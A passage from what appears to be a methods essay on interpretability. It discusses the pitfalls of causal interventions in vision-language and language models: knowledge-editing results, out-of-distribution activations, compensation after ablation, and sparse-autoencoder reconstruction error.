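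In InstructBLIP, the top neurons for the named text and for the image overlapped by only about 2 percent. The top neurons for the two inputs combined overlapped with those for the image by about 93 percent and hardly at all with those for the text, so adding the name to the image changed little about which neurons mattered most. But some of these neurons may respond to any image, since the combined input also contained one. Pairing the named text with an unrelated photograph would test that.

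Fu and colleagues then edited facts in the model and checked whether it gave the new answer. The title describes a common failure, where an edit works for image and text together but not for text alone. The table shows exact answers in InstructBLIP.

| Editing method | Image and text | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 99.6% | 28.1% |
| FiNE | 86.5% | 68.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| DECODE, their own method | 91.7% | 96.3% |

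SERAC stores edits in an external memory, so its failure shows that it didn't retrieve the edit for the text-only question, which is little evidence about neurons. FiNE edits neurons, so its results are better evidence that a change can depend on having an image. Fine-tuning avoided the failure but greatly changed the model's answers to unrelated questions.

DECODE edits the image and text neurons in turn. After it had edited only the image neurons in InstructBLIP, the model answered 86.7 percent of the text-only questions correctly. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the knowledge sits in separate pathways, since editing the image neurons affected answers to text-only questions.

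Success on joint inputs can't show that a latent integrates the two modalities. When a photograph and a name identify the same person, the model needs only one of them. The interaction test also needs image-only and text-only conditions, and a question that can't be answered from either input alone.

### Activations outside their normal range

An intervention can give the model activations that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this across many methods and noted that some experiments multiply features by up to 15. When Nakai and colleagues changed the later-step neurons, half of the speech outputs they checked manually collapsed into repetition, compared with a tenth when they changed random neurons.

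An intervention may produce the expected answer through a route the model never normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested for this by adding hidden units to four language models. The units were inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could become active during an intervention. On a task about pronouns, two common measures of how far an edited activation is from normal ones did worse than chance at identifying successes that depended on the hidden units.

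Their better check reruns the intervention while keeping every later neuron within its range on normal inputs with the same answer. If the effect disappears, it relied on abnormal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left their normal ranges. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

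Researchers can reduce the problem by setting a latent to values it takes on other real inputs. Most latents are zero on some real inputs, but zeroing a dog latent while leaving fur, leash and bark latents active may still create an unusual combination of activations.

### Other components that compensate

After an ablation, the rest of the model may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer from a language model increased the effect of another, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect compensation in several models. An interaction can therefore survive the removal of a latent that normally carries it.

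Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup switching on is often a component that was already opposing the removed signal. They studied neurons and other directions in four language models that judged statements true or false. They weakened the main true-or-false signal by degrees and fitted each downstream direction's contribution to the answer with a straight line:

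E(λ) = own + γλ

At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it is reversed. For example, if own were 0.2 and γ were −0.5, the direction would contribute −0.3 at λ = 1 and 0.2 at λ = 0. Of the 81 testable directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

A single ablation measures the interaction at only one altered value of the latent, so it can't show whether the interaction changes steadily or switches suddenly. The control is to change the latent in several steps within its normal range and measure the interaction at each step.

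Another control is to remove likely backups together with the latent. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this with a group of eleven attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The effects of removing each head separately added up to 0.67, but removing them together had an effect of 1.30. For random groups of the same size, the separate effects added up to roughly the joint effect. If an interaction disappears only when two latents are removed together, each can probably produce it without the other.

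*Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that when an ablation removes information at one token, the model can recover it from another, so the researcher should remove the latent at every position. According to *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026), features that steer well when amplified separately can interfere when amplified together, so a weak joint effect is poor evidence that the model combines them subadditively.

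### Reconstruction error

Zhang and colleagues pass the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ to the next layer in place of x, which changes the model even before they remove anything. In the toy autoencoder from the beginning, x was (0.9, 0.3) and x̂ was (0.8, 0.2). Removing the grass latent from x̂ gives (0.8, 0), but 0.1 of each number's drop from x comes from reconstruction error.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) avoids this by adding the original error back. In this example, the result is (0.9, 0.1), which differs from x only by the grass latent's contribution. It also compares each ablation with removing random latents that are active about as often and as strongly. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead measures every effect relative to the unablated reconstruction. None of its eight chosen latents changed the predicted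 class when removed alone.

Zhang and colleagues set the latent's value before TopK selects which latents stay active. Zeroing an active latent at that point lets the next strongest one take its place, so the ablation changes two latents. Zeroing the latent after TopK prevents this.

The drawback of adding the error back is that the error may contain part of the interaction. To check, a researcher can run all four inputs with the plain reconstruction and no ablation. If the interaction falls from 2 to 0.5, the autoencoder has missed most of it, and removing latents one by one can't show where the missing part comes from.
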